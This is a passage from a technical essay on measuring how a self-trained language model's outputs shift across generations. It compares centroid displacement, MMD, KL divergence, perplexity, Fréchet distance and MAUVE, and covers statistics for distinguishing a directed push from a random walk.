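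$$\mu_t-\mu_0=\sum_k(q_k-p_k)\,m_{0,k}+\sum_k q_k\,(m_{t,k}-m_{0,k}).$$

The first sum is how far the centroid would shift if the later model wrote the same things as the base model but in different proportions. The second is the shift caused by movement of the clusters. When the small cluster disappears, the first sum accounts for the whole shift of $0.1D$. If both clusters had moved by $0.1D$ in that direction, the displacement would be the same, but the second sum would account for all of it.

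The split depends on how the outputs are clustered. If one cluster contains both thrillers and romances, a loss of thrillers will appear in the second sum as movement. The shares should also come from counting outputs, as they do here, because a researcher can often find weights that reproduce the new centroid whether or not the old outputs remain.

### When the outputs change but the mean does not

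Conversely, a model's outputs can change while their centroid stays in place. Suppose the first coordinate of the embedding represents how optimistic a text is and the second how technical it is. The base model writes equal numbers of optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The later model writes equal numbers of technical and chatty ones, at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The two models have no outputs in common, but both centroids are at the origin. Total variance and effective rank are both 1 for each model, so measures of spread do not detect the change either.

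Energy distance does register it. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent outputs of the base model and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent outputs of the later one, the energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

It compares the distances between the two sets with the distances inside each set, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. For the forecasts it is $2\times1.41-1-1=0.83$. The distances must not be squared, because the variances would then cancel and leave $2\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2$, which depends only on the centroid displacement.

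Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes the same comparison with a similarity function, called a kernel, in place of distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

The usual choice is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is the distance-based similarity mentioned earlier for the Vendi score. As *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (2026) explains, the kernel implicitly maps each item to a vector in a larger space, and MMD is the distance between the two centroids in that space. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions have the same centroid there only if they are identical.

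Both distances also rise when a cluster disappears, so they are good for detecting changes that the centroid misses. A researcher still needs measures of spread and coverage to find out what kind of change occurred.

### A very wide kernel compares only the means

The bandwidth determines which changes MMD can detect in practice. The table compares two changes. The first is the switch from optimistic and pessimistic forecasts to technical and chatty ones. The second is a simple shift, in which every base output moves half a standard deviation at right angles to the line between the two clusters.

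| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Squared MMD, complete switch | Squared MMD, simple shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

Replacing every output counts for three times as much as the shift at a bandwidth of 1, but only 1/25 as much at a bandwidth of 10.

This happens because $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ is close to $1-d^2/2\sigma^2$ when the distance $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$. The constant terms cancel, which leaves averages of squared distances. Those depend only on the means, as in the squared version of energy distance, and the result is

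$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves this limit for data with one coordinate. When the means are equal, the covariances determine the remaining squared MMD. *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices* (2026) shows that it then falls as the inverse fourth power of the bandwidth.

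Andersson and Molén (2026), in *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models*, prove a similar result for a training method that uses a kernel to compare real and generated data, then moves the generator's outputs in the direction given by that comparison. As the kernel widens, this direction approaches the difference between the two means. They tested one distribution with clusters at $-1.5$ and $1.5$ against another with a single cluster at 0. The training signal faded toward zero as the kernel widened, even though the two distributions remained equally different.

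This problem also occurs at ordinary bandwidths, such as the common choice of setting $\sigma$ to the median distance between outputs. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) tested that rule on embeddings from three music and audio encoders, using a shift of the mean and a rotation matched to it in size. MMD detected the shift in all 20 trials with every encoder, but it detected the rotation in only 1, 4 and 0 of 20 trials with the three encoders. Across fifteen pairs of music collections, the MMD statistic was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times the value predicted from the means alone, so it gave almost the same information as centroid displacement. A likely reason is that in an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, most distances are close to the median, and over such a narrow range the kernel is nearly linear in squared distance. The same argument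 applies to energy distance, although it has no bandwidth.

In simulations from *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025), Gaussian kernels with small bandwidths were worse than a linear kernel at detecting when distributions differed only in their means. Using several bandwidths covers both movement and narrowing, as long as the bandwidths stay the same for every generation. If the researcher recalculates the median bandwidth for each generation, it will shrink as the outputs narrow, and this will account for part of the change in MMD. *Continuous-time learning of probability distributions* (2026) avoids such artificial variation in patients' data over time by fixing the bandwidth for each patient.

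### Web text from different years

Thomas and colleagues measured how far the yearly centroids of web text had moved and whether the embeddings had become more or less densely packed. They measured density by the average distance from each document to its tenth nearest neighbour. With two encoders, this distance changed by less than 10% of the centroid's displacement, and they conclude that the text changed mainly in location and not in local density.

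Checking the distances between neighbours cannot rule out a lost cluster. If a cluster containing a tenth of the documents disappears and the sample size stays the same, the remaining clusters become about 11% denser. In ten dimensions, this shortens the distances between neighbours by only about 1%, even though the centroid may have moved by a third of a standard deviation. Thomas and colleagues also found that the mix of subject areas changed over the years, which probably accounts for some of the displacement.

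Part of the change came from how the pages were collected. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Changing the prompts or filters partway through a self-training chain could also move the centroid. The study is also weak evidence about self-training on the open web, because the centroids were moving long before the estimated share of AI-written text began to rise, which happened only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

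### Hidden states after fine-tuning

Some studies compute centroids from hidden states, the internal vectors a model computes as it processes text. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems by several methods and plotted how far their hidden-state centroids moved from the original model's. Dynamic fine-tuning, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, often moved the centroid farthest for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

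The distance did not predict how much the model forgot. Dynamic fine-tuning, which had the largest displacement, did the least damage to average accuracy on six benchmarks outside mathematics, reducing it by 3.5 points compared with 6.2 for standard fine-tuning. But it did the most damage when a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, losing 3.5 points while standard fine-tuning gained 0.6. The plots also show only two dimensions, so they may leave out some of the movement.

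If a frozen encoder embeds a self-trained model's outputs, any difference between two generations' embeddings must come from the texts. The model's own hidden states are a poor choice for tracking its outputs because training changes how the model computes them, so their centroid can move even if the model keeps writing the same texts.

### Padding as a control

Aleksandrov and colleagues tested whether a large average movement indicates a useful change. They adapted Gemma 2 2B to label toxic comments, either by rewriting its instructions or by training extra vectors to input alongside the text. As a control, they lengthened the prompt with padding unrelated to the task. They calculated how much of the change in the hidden states was common to all comments by dividing the squared length of the average shift by the average squared length of the individual shifts.

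At layer 6, early in the network, the shared part of the shift was 95% for padding and 96% to 98% for the real adaptations. At layer 18, it was 48% for padding and 57% to 68% for the adaptations. The adaptations improved the labels and padding made them worse, so a large shared shift did not distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one. The size of the movement did not distinguish them either, because padding moved the hidden states less than any of the adaptations but was the only change that lowered the score.

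Aleksandrov and colleagues also added the average shift to the unadapted model, which recovered about 2% of the improvement, no more than a random shift of the same length. Replacing the hidden state for each comment individually transferred most of the difference in the model's next-token predictions. The part of the change that mattered varied from comment to comment, so averaging removed it.

This experiment changed the prompts and not the weights, so it doesn't show how far self-training moves a model. But it is a reason to repeat the control Srivastava used for entropy, a copy of the base model trained on human text for the same number of updates. If that copy's centroid moves just as far, the distance alone isn't evidence that training on the model's own outputs caused the movement. Text length also needs a control, because an encoder may place long and short answers in different regions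 even when their content is the same. Cutting all outputs to the same length before embedding them would show how much of the displacement remains.

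## Divergence from the base model

Centroid displacement and kernel distances depend on where an encoder places each text. KL divergence needs no encoder because it uses the probabilities that the two models assign to each text. It detects any change in the output distribution, including changes that leave the centroid in place, but it rises whether the outputs narrow or move.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

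Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over texts and $q$ the later model's. The divergence from the later model to the base model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log q(x)-\log p(x)\big].$$

To estimate the later model's divergence from the base model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the later model and $p$ is the base model, a researcher samples texts from the later model, subtracts each text's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the later model, and averages the differences. Natural logarithms give the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, requires samples from the base model instead. If the models answer prompts, the researcher averages over the prompts, so variety between prompts does not affect the result.

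The divergence rises under both contraction and displacement. Under contraction, the later model shifts probability from some texts to the ones it still produces, so its probability $q(x)$ for those texts is larger than the base model's $p(x)$. Under displacement, the later model produces texts that the base model rarely produced, so $q(x)$ is again larger than $p(x)$.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the simple average is unbiased but noisy, and can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. They propose calculating the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in the sampled texts and summing the results. They tested this on a GPT-2 model of film reviews before and after training it to write positive ones. With one text for each of 512 prompts, both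 methods gave an average of 6.76, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for theirs. The simple method would therefore need about twice as many texts for the same precision.

A popular alternative adds $p(x)/q(x)-1$ to each difference, which prevents negative estimates. In the same test it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It was unstable because occasional texts, in this case negative reviews, were far more probable under the original model than under the trained one. Contraction creates such gaps in probability, so this is a poor estimator for measuring it.

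The samples and the log-probabilities must also come from the same distribution. If a researcher samples with top-p truncation, which gives a distribution $q'$, but uses the untruncated log-probabilities, the average approaches $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q'\,\|\,p)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q'\,\|\,q)$. This difference can be negative even with unlimited samples. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids the problem. Comparisons should also control for text length, because the divergence adds up over tokens.

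### Comparing the two directions

If both distributions are Gaussian, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_t$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_t$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose the standard deviation halves and the mean stays the same. The divergence from the later model to the base model is $0.693+0.125-0.5=0.318$ nats, and the divergence from the base model to the later one is 0.807 nats. If the mean instead shifts by about 0.80 standard deviations and the standard deviation stays the same, the divergence is 0.318 nats in both directions. A researcher who computed only the divergence from the later model to the base could not tell these two changes apart.

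For one-dimensional Gaussians, comparing the divergence in the two directions always shows whether the spread has changed. The divergence from base to later is larger than the reverse if the outputs have narrowed and smaller if they have widened, however far the mean has moved. This rule doesn't hold for distributions in general. If the story model's openings go from 40% weather, 30% dialogue, 20% waking and 10% letter to 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% respectively, the entropy stays the same, but the divergence is 0.32 nats from base to later and 0.24 from later to base. Under the Gaussian rule, that difference would be mistaken for narrowing.

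As with the narrowed story model, the divergence from base to later is infinite if the later model gives no probability to something the base model writes. In neural models this normally happens only with truncated sampling. Without truncation the divergence is finite, but it can depend heavily on rare texts. If 1% of the base model's outputs are letters, and the later model makes each letter $e^{50}$ times less probable, the letters add 0.5 nats to the divergence. A sample of 100 base texts has a 37% chance of containing no letters, and the estimate would then miss this contribution.

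The divergence from the later model to the base model changes little under the same loss. If a model drops a share $\epsilon$ of its outputs and keeps the rest in proportion, this divergence is $-\log(1-\epsilon)$, which is 0.01 nats for a loss of 1% and 0.69 nats for a loss of half.

As Verine and colleagues note, the standard training objective minimises the divergence from the data to the model. In self-training, this objective penalises the next model for giving low probability to texts in its training sample, but not for losing texts that the sample happened to miss.

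### Perplexity under the base model

The divergence from later to base is the difference between two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=H(q,p)-H(q),$$

where $H(q,p)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\log p(x)$ is the cross-entropy of the later model's text under the base model and $H(q)$ is the later model's own entropy. The perplexity of the later model's text under the base model is the exponential of this cross-entropy per token. (In Srivastava's experiments the roles were reversed, since the later models' perplexity was measured on a human novel.)

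At generation 0 the two models are the same, so the cross-entropy equals the base model's entropy, $H(p)$. The change since then is

$$H(q,p)-H(p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\big[H(q)-H(p)\big].$$

The table shows this for four changes to a Gaussian, in nats. Shifts are in starting standard deviations.

| Change | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Divergence, later to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation halves | −0.375 | −0.693 | 0.318 |
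| Mean shifts by 0.80 | +0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Standard deviation doubles | +1.500 | +0.693 | 0.807 |
| Standard deviation halves, mean shifts by 0.87 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |

Narrowing lowers both the cross-entropy under the base model and the later model's own entropy, while movement raises only the cross-entropy. Text that becomes more probable under the base model suggests narrowing. Since the divergence cannot be negative, any fall in cross-entropy since generation 0 means the later model's entropy has fallen by at least as much. Text that becomes less probable suggests movement or widening, and entropy is needed to distinguish them. Stable entropy points to movement, while rising entropy points to widening, with or without movement. If entropy falls while the text becomes less probable, the outputs have probably both narrowed and moved.

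Perplexity can stay the same even when a model's outputs have changed. In the last row of the table, narrowing and movement cancel each other exactly. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced poor text with a normal perplexity. They chose the first 15% of the tokens at random, then chose the rest to keep the running perplexity close to that of human text. The final perplexity differed from the human value by only 0.05.

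The perplexity also doesn't measure quality. Franca and Tong (2026) prove in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that a model has the lowest possible perplexity if it always writes the same text, the one most probable under the scoring model. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) show in *Generative Frontiers* how sensitive perplexity is to entropy. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token, the perplexity falls by about 10%. They recommend sampling each model at a range of temperatures and comparing models at equal entropy. When the later model's entropy equals the base model's, the rise in cross-entropy equals the divergence.

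### Which entropy to use

The entropy in these equations is the entropy over whole texts. A researcher with access to the later model's log-probabilities can estimate it by averaging $-\log q(x)$ over the model's own samples. Franca and Tong argue that without those log-probabilities, a practical number of samples is not enough, because there are far too many possible texts.

Many studies instead use unigram entropy, the entropy of the tokens within a text. Pynadath and colleagues assume that it ranks models in the same order as whole-text entropy. A generator built by Franca and Tong is a counterexample. It repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, and its output is the same every time. Its whole-text entropy is therefore zero, but its unigram entropy was 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real web text. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the real text's 17.1. A similar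 generator with 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4 on a news benchmark, compared with 56.9 for real text.

In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of one text. Unigram entropy stayed the same and perplexity improved.

### When movement makes text more probable

A model's outputs can also become more probable under the base model because they have moved toward replies the base model already produced often. Suppose that 10% of the base model's replies come from ten stock replies, each with a probability of 1%, and the other 90% come from 9,000 individual replies, each with a probability of 0.01%. In the later model, 90% are stock replies and 10% are individual ones.

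If the two groups have the same spread in embedding space and their centroids are a distance $D$ apart, the overall centroid moves by $0.8D$ and the total variance does not change. The embeddings therefore show movement without any loss of spread, although the fall in cross-entropy from 8.75 to 5.07 nats looks like narrowing. Entropy must also fall because there are fewer stock replies, but the later model can still write every reply.

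The guarantee about entropy applies only to comparisons with generation 0. Suppose the mean of a Gaussian chain is one standard deviation from the base model's mean in generation 3 and half a standard deviation away in generation 4, while its spread stays the same. Its cross-entropy under the base model falls by 0.375 nats, the same amount as when the standard deviation halves in the table.

If an unrelated model scores the text, lower perplexity does not guarantee that the outputs have narrowed, because they may only have moved toward that model's style. When Kornhardt and colleagues scored text with GPT-2 Large, that model's own text had a perplexity of 7.5, lower than the 8.5 for text from the larger GPT-2 XL.

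### Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance, a common measure in image generation, splits a change into a mean term and a covariance term. A researcher embeds both sets of outputs and fits a Gaussian to each. The distance is the smallest average squared distance that points would have to travel to turn one Gaussian into the other. The formula, as given by Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, is

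$$\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_t-2\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The mean term is the squared centroid displacement. In one dimension, the covariance term is $(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2$. Halving a standard deviation of 1 gives a distance of 0.25, while shifting the mean by 0.80 gives 0.64. The KL divergence from later to base is the same for both changes. How much of a change counts as movement therefore depends partly on the measure.

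The covariance term can't show whether outputs have narrowed, because it is 0.25 both when the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 and when it rises from 1 to 1.5. It can also be positive when outputs have moved but their total variance is unchanged. For example, when the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts described earlier are replaced by technical and chatty ones, the mean term is 0 and the covariance term is 2. Reporting the total variance as well would show whether the spread has fallen.

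Lee and Kim also split the distance by direction, which can show when movement and narrowing affect it in opposite ways. They compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a collection of photographs. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance, and along it the generated images had shifted toward simpler compositions. Using 50 processing steps instead of 15 increased this shift, which raised the distance, but the variance in many less important directions fell by about 1.5%, which lowered it. Lee and Kim studied images, video and proteins, but the same calculation would work with text embeddings.

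Fréchet distance misses any change that leaves the mean and covariance the same. *FLD+* (2024) illustrates this with a Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians that have the same overall mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

Evidence on whether text embeddings are close to Gaussian is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Generative Clustering of Documents* (2024) reports that the embeddings of texts generated for one document often form several clusters. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) plots embeddings of product reviews and news along their two main directions and finds them roughly Gaussian, but this is weak support for the assumption because the plots show only two of 768 directions. In experiments by Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, Fréchet distance also gave the wrong trend, improving as generated texts grew longer even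 though long texts tend to wander off topic.

### MAUVE's two kinds of error

MAUVE is based on both directions of KL divergence between the model's text distribution $q$ and a reference distribution $p$. Pillutla and colleagues define a Type I error as text that the model produces but that is unlikely under the reference, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. A Type II error is text in the reference that the model fails to produce, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. The reference is normally human text, but for a self-trained model it can be the base model's output.

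Either divergence can be infinite, so they compare each distribution with a mixture of the two, $r_\lambda=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$. Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 traces a curve through the points

$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,r_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r_\lambda)}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under this curve, which is 1 when the distributions are identical. To estimate it, they embedded 5,000 texts from each source, grouped all the embeddings into 500 clusters, and used each source's share of texts in each cluster as its probabilities.

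The area doesn't distinguish narrowing from widening, because swapping the two distributions only reflects the curve. A chain that goes from four kinds of opening to two gets the same area as one that goes from two to four. The area also has a floor of about 0.004 when $c=5$, which it reaches whenever no cluster contains texts from both sources, however far apart the sources are. Franca and Tong's list of 400 common tokens scored exactly 0.004.

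The curve is more informative than the area under it because its two ends give the two KL divergences between the cluster shares. For the news generator Grover, top-p sampling gave slightly fewer Type I errors than unrestricted sampling but more Type II errors, as expected from narrowing.

Pillutla and colleagues found that changing the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 hardly affected how MAUVE ranked models. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score itself still depended on the sample size at 5,000 texts, when the number of clusters was a tenth of the number of texts. These findings are compatible, but a researcher who follows one chain needs stable scores as well as stable rankings. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows why there is no ideal number of clusters. More clusters describe the distributions in finer detail but leave fewer texts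 in each one, which makes each cluster's estimated share of the texts noisier. Using the same clusters for every generation would at least prevent changes in the grouping from looking like changes in the outputs.

The encoder can also hide changes. MAUVE often represents a text by the encoder's internal vector at the last token, and Kornhardt and colleagues found that this method missed random tokens inserted near the beginning. According to *ACTG-ARL* (2025), several common encoders ignore everything after the first 75 to 256 tokens, and weaker encoders can inflate the score. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters responded to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes.

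### What each measure requires

Some measures work when a researcher has only the texts. Franca and Tong propose one, Jeffreys coding divergence, that does not need an encoder either. They fit a compression program to each set of texts and measure how many extra bits per byte it needs for new texts from the other set. The results in the two directions approximate the two KL divergences, but only for patterns within short stretches of text.

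| Measure | Requirements besides samples | Main weakness for text |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, both directions | Log-probabilities from both models | Rare texts can dominate the direction from base to later |
| Perplexity under the base model | The base model's log-probabilities | Needs entropy to separate movement from widening |
| Fréchet distance | An encoder | Compares only means and covariances |
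| MAUVE | An encoder and clusters | The score hides the direction of the change and has a floor |
| Jeffreys coding divergence | None | Misses long-range structure and meaning |

KL divergence also treats two paraphrases as unrelated outcomes, so a trivial change in wording can outweigh a large change in content. If the base model opened 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and the later model opens all of them that way, with nothing else changed, the divergence from later to base is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. That is over 14 times the divergence from halving the standard deviation in the Gaussian example. Yet an encoder might place the new answers almost exactly where it placed the old ones.

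## Whether successive changes keep the same direction

A centroid displacement or a KL divergence measures the size of a change since generation 0, but not whether the chain got there by repeated steps in one direction or by wandering. Testing this requires examining the increments, which are the changes from one generation to the next, and checking whether independent chains move the same way.

### Three statistics for a single chain

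The increment of a single feature with value $m_t$, such as the share of story openings about the weather, is $m_t-m_{t-1}$. The increment of the centroid $\mu_t$ is the vector $\Delta_t=\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}$.

Sign agreement is the share of successive increments of one feature that have the same sign. A chain of ten generations has ten increments and so nine successive pairs. For centroids, the equivalent is the cosine between successive increments, which is 1 if the chain keeps going the same way, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it turns back. Path straightness divides the net displacement by the total length of the path:

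$$\cos(\Delta_t,\Delta_{t+1})=\frac{\Delta_t\cdot\Delta_{t+1}}{\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{t+1}\rVert},\qquad \text{straightness}=\frac{\lVert\mu_T-\mu_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\Delta_t\rVert}.$$

In a random walk, each step is independent of the last and equally likely to go either way. Successive steps therefore have the same sign half the time, and the cosine between them averages 0. In a space with many coordinates, independent steps are nearly perpendicular, so $T$ steps of length $s$ give a net displacement of about $s\sqrt T$. The path is $sT$ long, so the straightness (net displacement divided by path length) is about $1/\sqrt T$.

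If the model doesn't change but each generation's value is measured with an independent error $e_t$, two successive increments are $e_t-e_{t-1}$ and $e_{t+1}-e_t$. They have the same sign only if the three errors are in rising or falling order. Those are two of six equally likely orders, so the signs agree a third of the time. The increments are also negatively correlated, because a high $e_t$ raises the first and lowers the second. If each error has variance $v$, the covariance is $-v$ and each increment has variance $2v$, so the correlation is $-1/2$. The net displacement is the difference between two errors, about as long as a single increment, so the straightness is about $1/T$.

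If each generation adds a constant push of $b$ with no randomness, all three statistics equal 1. If each generation also adds a random step with standard deviation $s$, an increment has the same sign as the push with probability $p=\Phi(b/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and two successive increments have the same sign with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The table gives typical values for ten generations.

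| What happens | Sign agreement | Increment cosine | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves, independent measurement error | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Random walk | 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Push as large as the random step | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Push alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Successive changes can reverse direction often even when a real push is present, if the push is smaller than the random step. If it is half as large, 31% of changes go against it and successive changes have the same sign only 57% of the time. Comparing every tenth generation makes the push ten times larger but the random part only about three times larger, so only 6% of changes go against the push. *Through Time and Across Traits*, which applies the same reasoning to human evolution, concludes that a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise at fine resolution and like a trend at coarse resolution.

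### How measurement error hides a direction

Real measurements combine movement with error. Let $b$ be the length of the push, $s^2$ the total variance of the random step across all coordinates and $v$ the total variance of the error in one measured centroid. The typical cosine between successive increments is then about

$$\frac{b^2-v}{b^2+s^2+2v}.$$

The error appears in the numerator because the two increments share the middle centroid. If $v$ exceeds $b^2$, a chain that moves steadily in one direction appears to turn back at every generation.

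Suppose the push is 0.05 starting standard deviations per generation and each model trains on 10,000 samples, so $s^2$ is 0.0001. If the researcher measures $k$ independent outputs per generation, $v$ is about $1/k$.

| Outputs measured per generation | Typical increment cosine |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.33 |
| 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

With 400 outputs, the cosine for this steadily moving chain is the same as for a random walk. Measurement error affects the total displacement much less. After ten generations, the push has moved the centroid by 0.5, while the error in the difference between the first and last centroids is about 0.07.

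One way to remove the bias is to compare increments that share no generation, such as the change from generation 0 to 1 and the change from 2 to 3. The other is to draw two separate samples from each generation and use one for the increment that ends there and the other for the increment that starts there. Both remove $v$ from the numerator, but the errors still lengthen the increments and pull the cosine toward 0. With 100 outputs, the cosine would be 0.11 instead of −0.33.

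Only errors that the next model does not inherit cause this reversal. When a finite training sample happens to fall to one side, the next model learns from it and keeps the shift, so that error becomes a real step in the walk.

A negative cosine can also come from a real pull toward the starting point, for example when original data stay in the training set. If the pull removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the displacement in each generation, successive increments eventually have a correlation of $-\alpha/2$. Embedding a second sample from the same models gives an estimate of $v$, which shows how much of the reversal could be due to measurement error.

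### Displacements that share a path

Comparing total displacements from generation 0 avoids the noisy increments, but similarity between these displacements does not show that the chain is keeping its direction. The displacement at generation 10 is the displacement at generation 9 plus one more step, so the two would point in similar directions even in a random walk.

Let $D_g$ and $D_h$ be the displacements at generations $g$ and $h$, with $g$ smaller than $h$. With independent steps of equal length $s$, only the first $g$ steps contribute to the expected value of $D_g\cdot D_h$, which is $gs^2$. The typical lengths are $s\sqrt g$ and $s\sqrt h$, so

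$$\cos(D_g,D_h)\approx\frac{gs^2}{s\sqrt g\;s\sqrt h}=\sqrt{\frac gh}.$$

In a random walk whose steps have equal variance, the correlation between positions is 0.95 for generations 9 and 10, and 0.71 for generations 5 and 10. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) uses the same covariance for fossil series, where the covariance between two dates equals the walk's variance at the earlier date.

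The effect is stronger if the steps shrink as the outputs narrow, because most of the movement then happens early and every later displacement includes it. For the Gaussian refitted to 100 of its own samples, the displacements at generations 100 and 500 would have a cosine of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for equal steps.

Errors in measuring generation 0 create a similar illusion. If no model moves, every displacement is the difference between a new error and the same starting error $e_0$, and any two displacements have a typical cosine of 0.5. This also applies to displacements from different chains if the researcher subtracts the same measured base centroid from both. Using a separate base sample for each chain prevents this effect between chains.

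Plots can also make a random walk look directed. Researchers often display a path of high-dimensional points with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed what this does to a random walk with far more dimensions than steps. In a long walk, the share of the variance along component $k$ is

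$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

or about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The position along component $k$ follows a smooth cosine, $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, over a walk of $n$ steps. The first component therefore goes steadily from one extreme to the other, and a plot of the first two shows a clean arch. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

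Text embeddings easily have enough dimensions for this to happen in a short chain. For ten generations of equal, independent steps, the first two components' exact shares of the variance are 62% and 16%, so neither a smooth curve nor a dominant first component is evidence of a push. A first component well above 62% would be better evidence, because a constant push adds variance along its own direction. A push as long as the random step would raise that share to about 94%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw such an excess in the weights of an image classifier during training, and the path of the weights resembled a random walk with a large push. Shrinking steps can also change the shares, so the comparison should use simulated walks with the same step lengths as the chain.

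### How displacement grows with time

The growth of displacement over a whole chain also helps distinguish a push from a random walk. Displacement grows in proportion to time under a push and to the square root of time in a random walk, so between generations 5 and 10 it doubles under a push but grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in a random walk. If nothing moves, measurement error produces an apparent displacement at generation 1 that then stays about the same. Subtracting the noise floor from the squared displacement removes most of this effect.

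Growth levels off if something pulls the model back, as outside data do in Zenil's equation. If the pull removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the displacement in each generation, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the distance first grows like a random walk's and then levels off at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

typical steps, after about $1/[\alpha(2-\alpha)]$ generations. With $\alpha=0.1$ this takes about five generations, so a ten-generation experiment would include most of the levelling. In many dimensions the model does not return to its starting point, but keeps wandering at that distance from it.

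Displacement may still have a consistent direction after it levels off. If the model also receives a push of $b$ per generation, its average position settles at $b/\alpha$, which is half a starting standard deviation from the origin when $b=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$. After that, the increments average zero, so their signs no longer reveal the push, but every chain should end up on the same side of the origin.

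Square-root growth isn't conclusive either. A push in one direction that weakens over time can produce it, and a random walk departs from it when the steps shrink. The growth curve works best as a check on an explanation that the directions of the changes already support.

Sign agreement can also be misleading when applied to the distance from generation 0. In a random walk with hundreds of dimensions, each new step is nearly perpendicular to the displacement so far, so this distance rises in almost every generation. Sign agreement would then be close to 1 even though the walk has no preferred direction. It needs a feature that can readily rise or fall, such as the position along a line chosen in advance.

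### Agreement across independent chains

Successive changes in one chain can keep the same direction because of the chain's own history. For example, a random excess of spaceship stories in one generation may make the next training run favour them further, or the training algorithm may carry over internal state that keeps the weights moving in the same direction. If each change repeats half of the previous one and adds a new random part, successive changes have a cosine of 0.5 and their signs agree two thirds of the time. A push as large as the random step gives similar figures, but when the persistence comes from a chain's history, another chain is just as likely to go the opposite way.

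Ergon shows that a single series can be misleading. Two series simulated from the same process, with an average step of 0.1 and a step variance of 10, both looked directional but went in opposite directions. This result is not surprising, because over the 1,000 time steps simulated, the average step adds up to a displacement of about 100, and the typical random displacement is also about 100.

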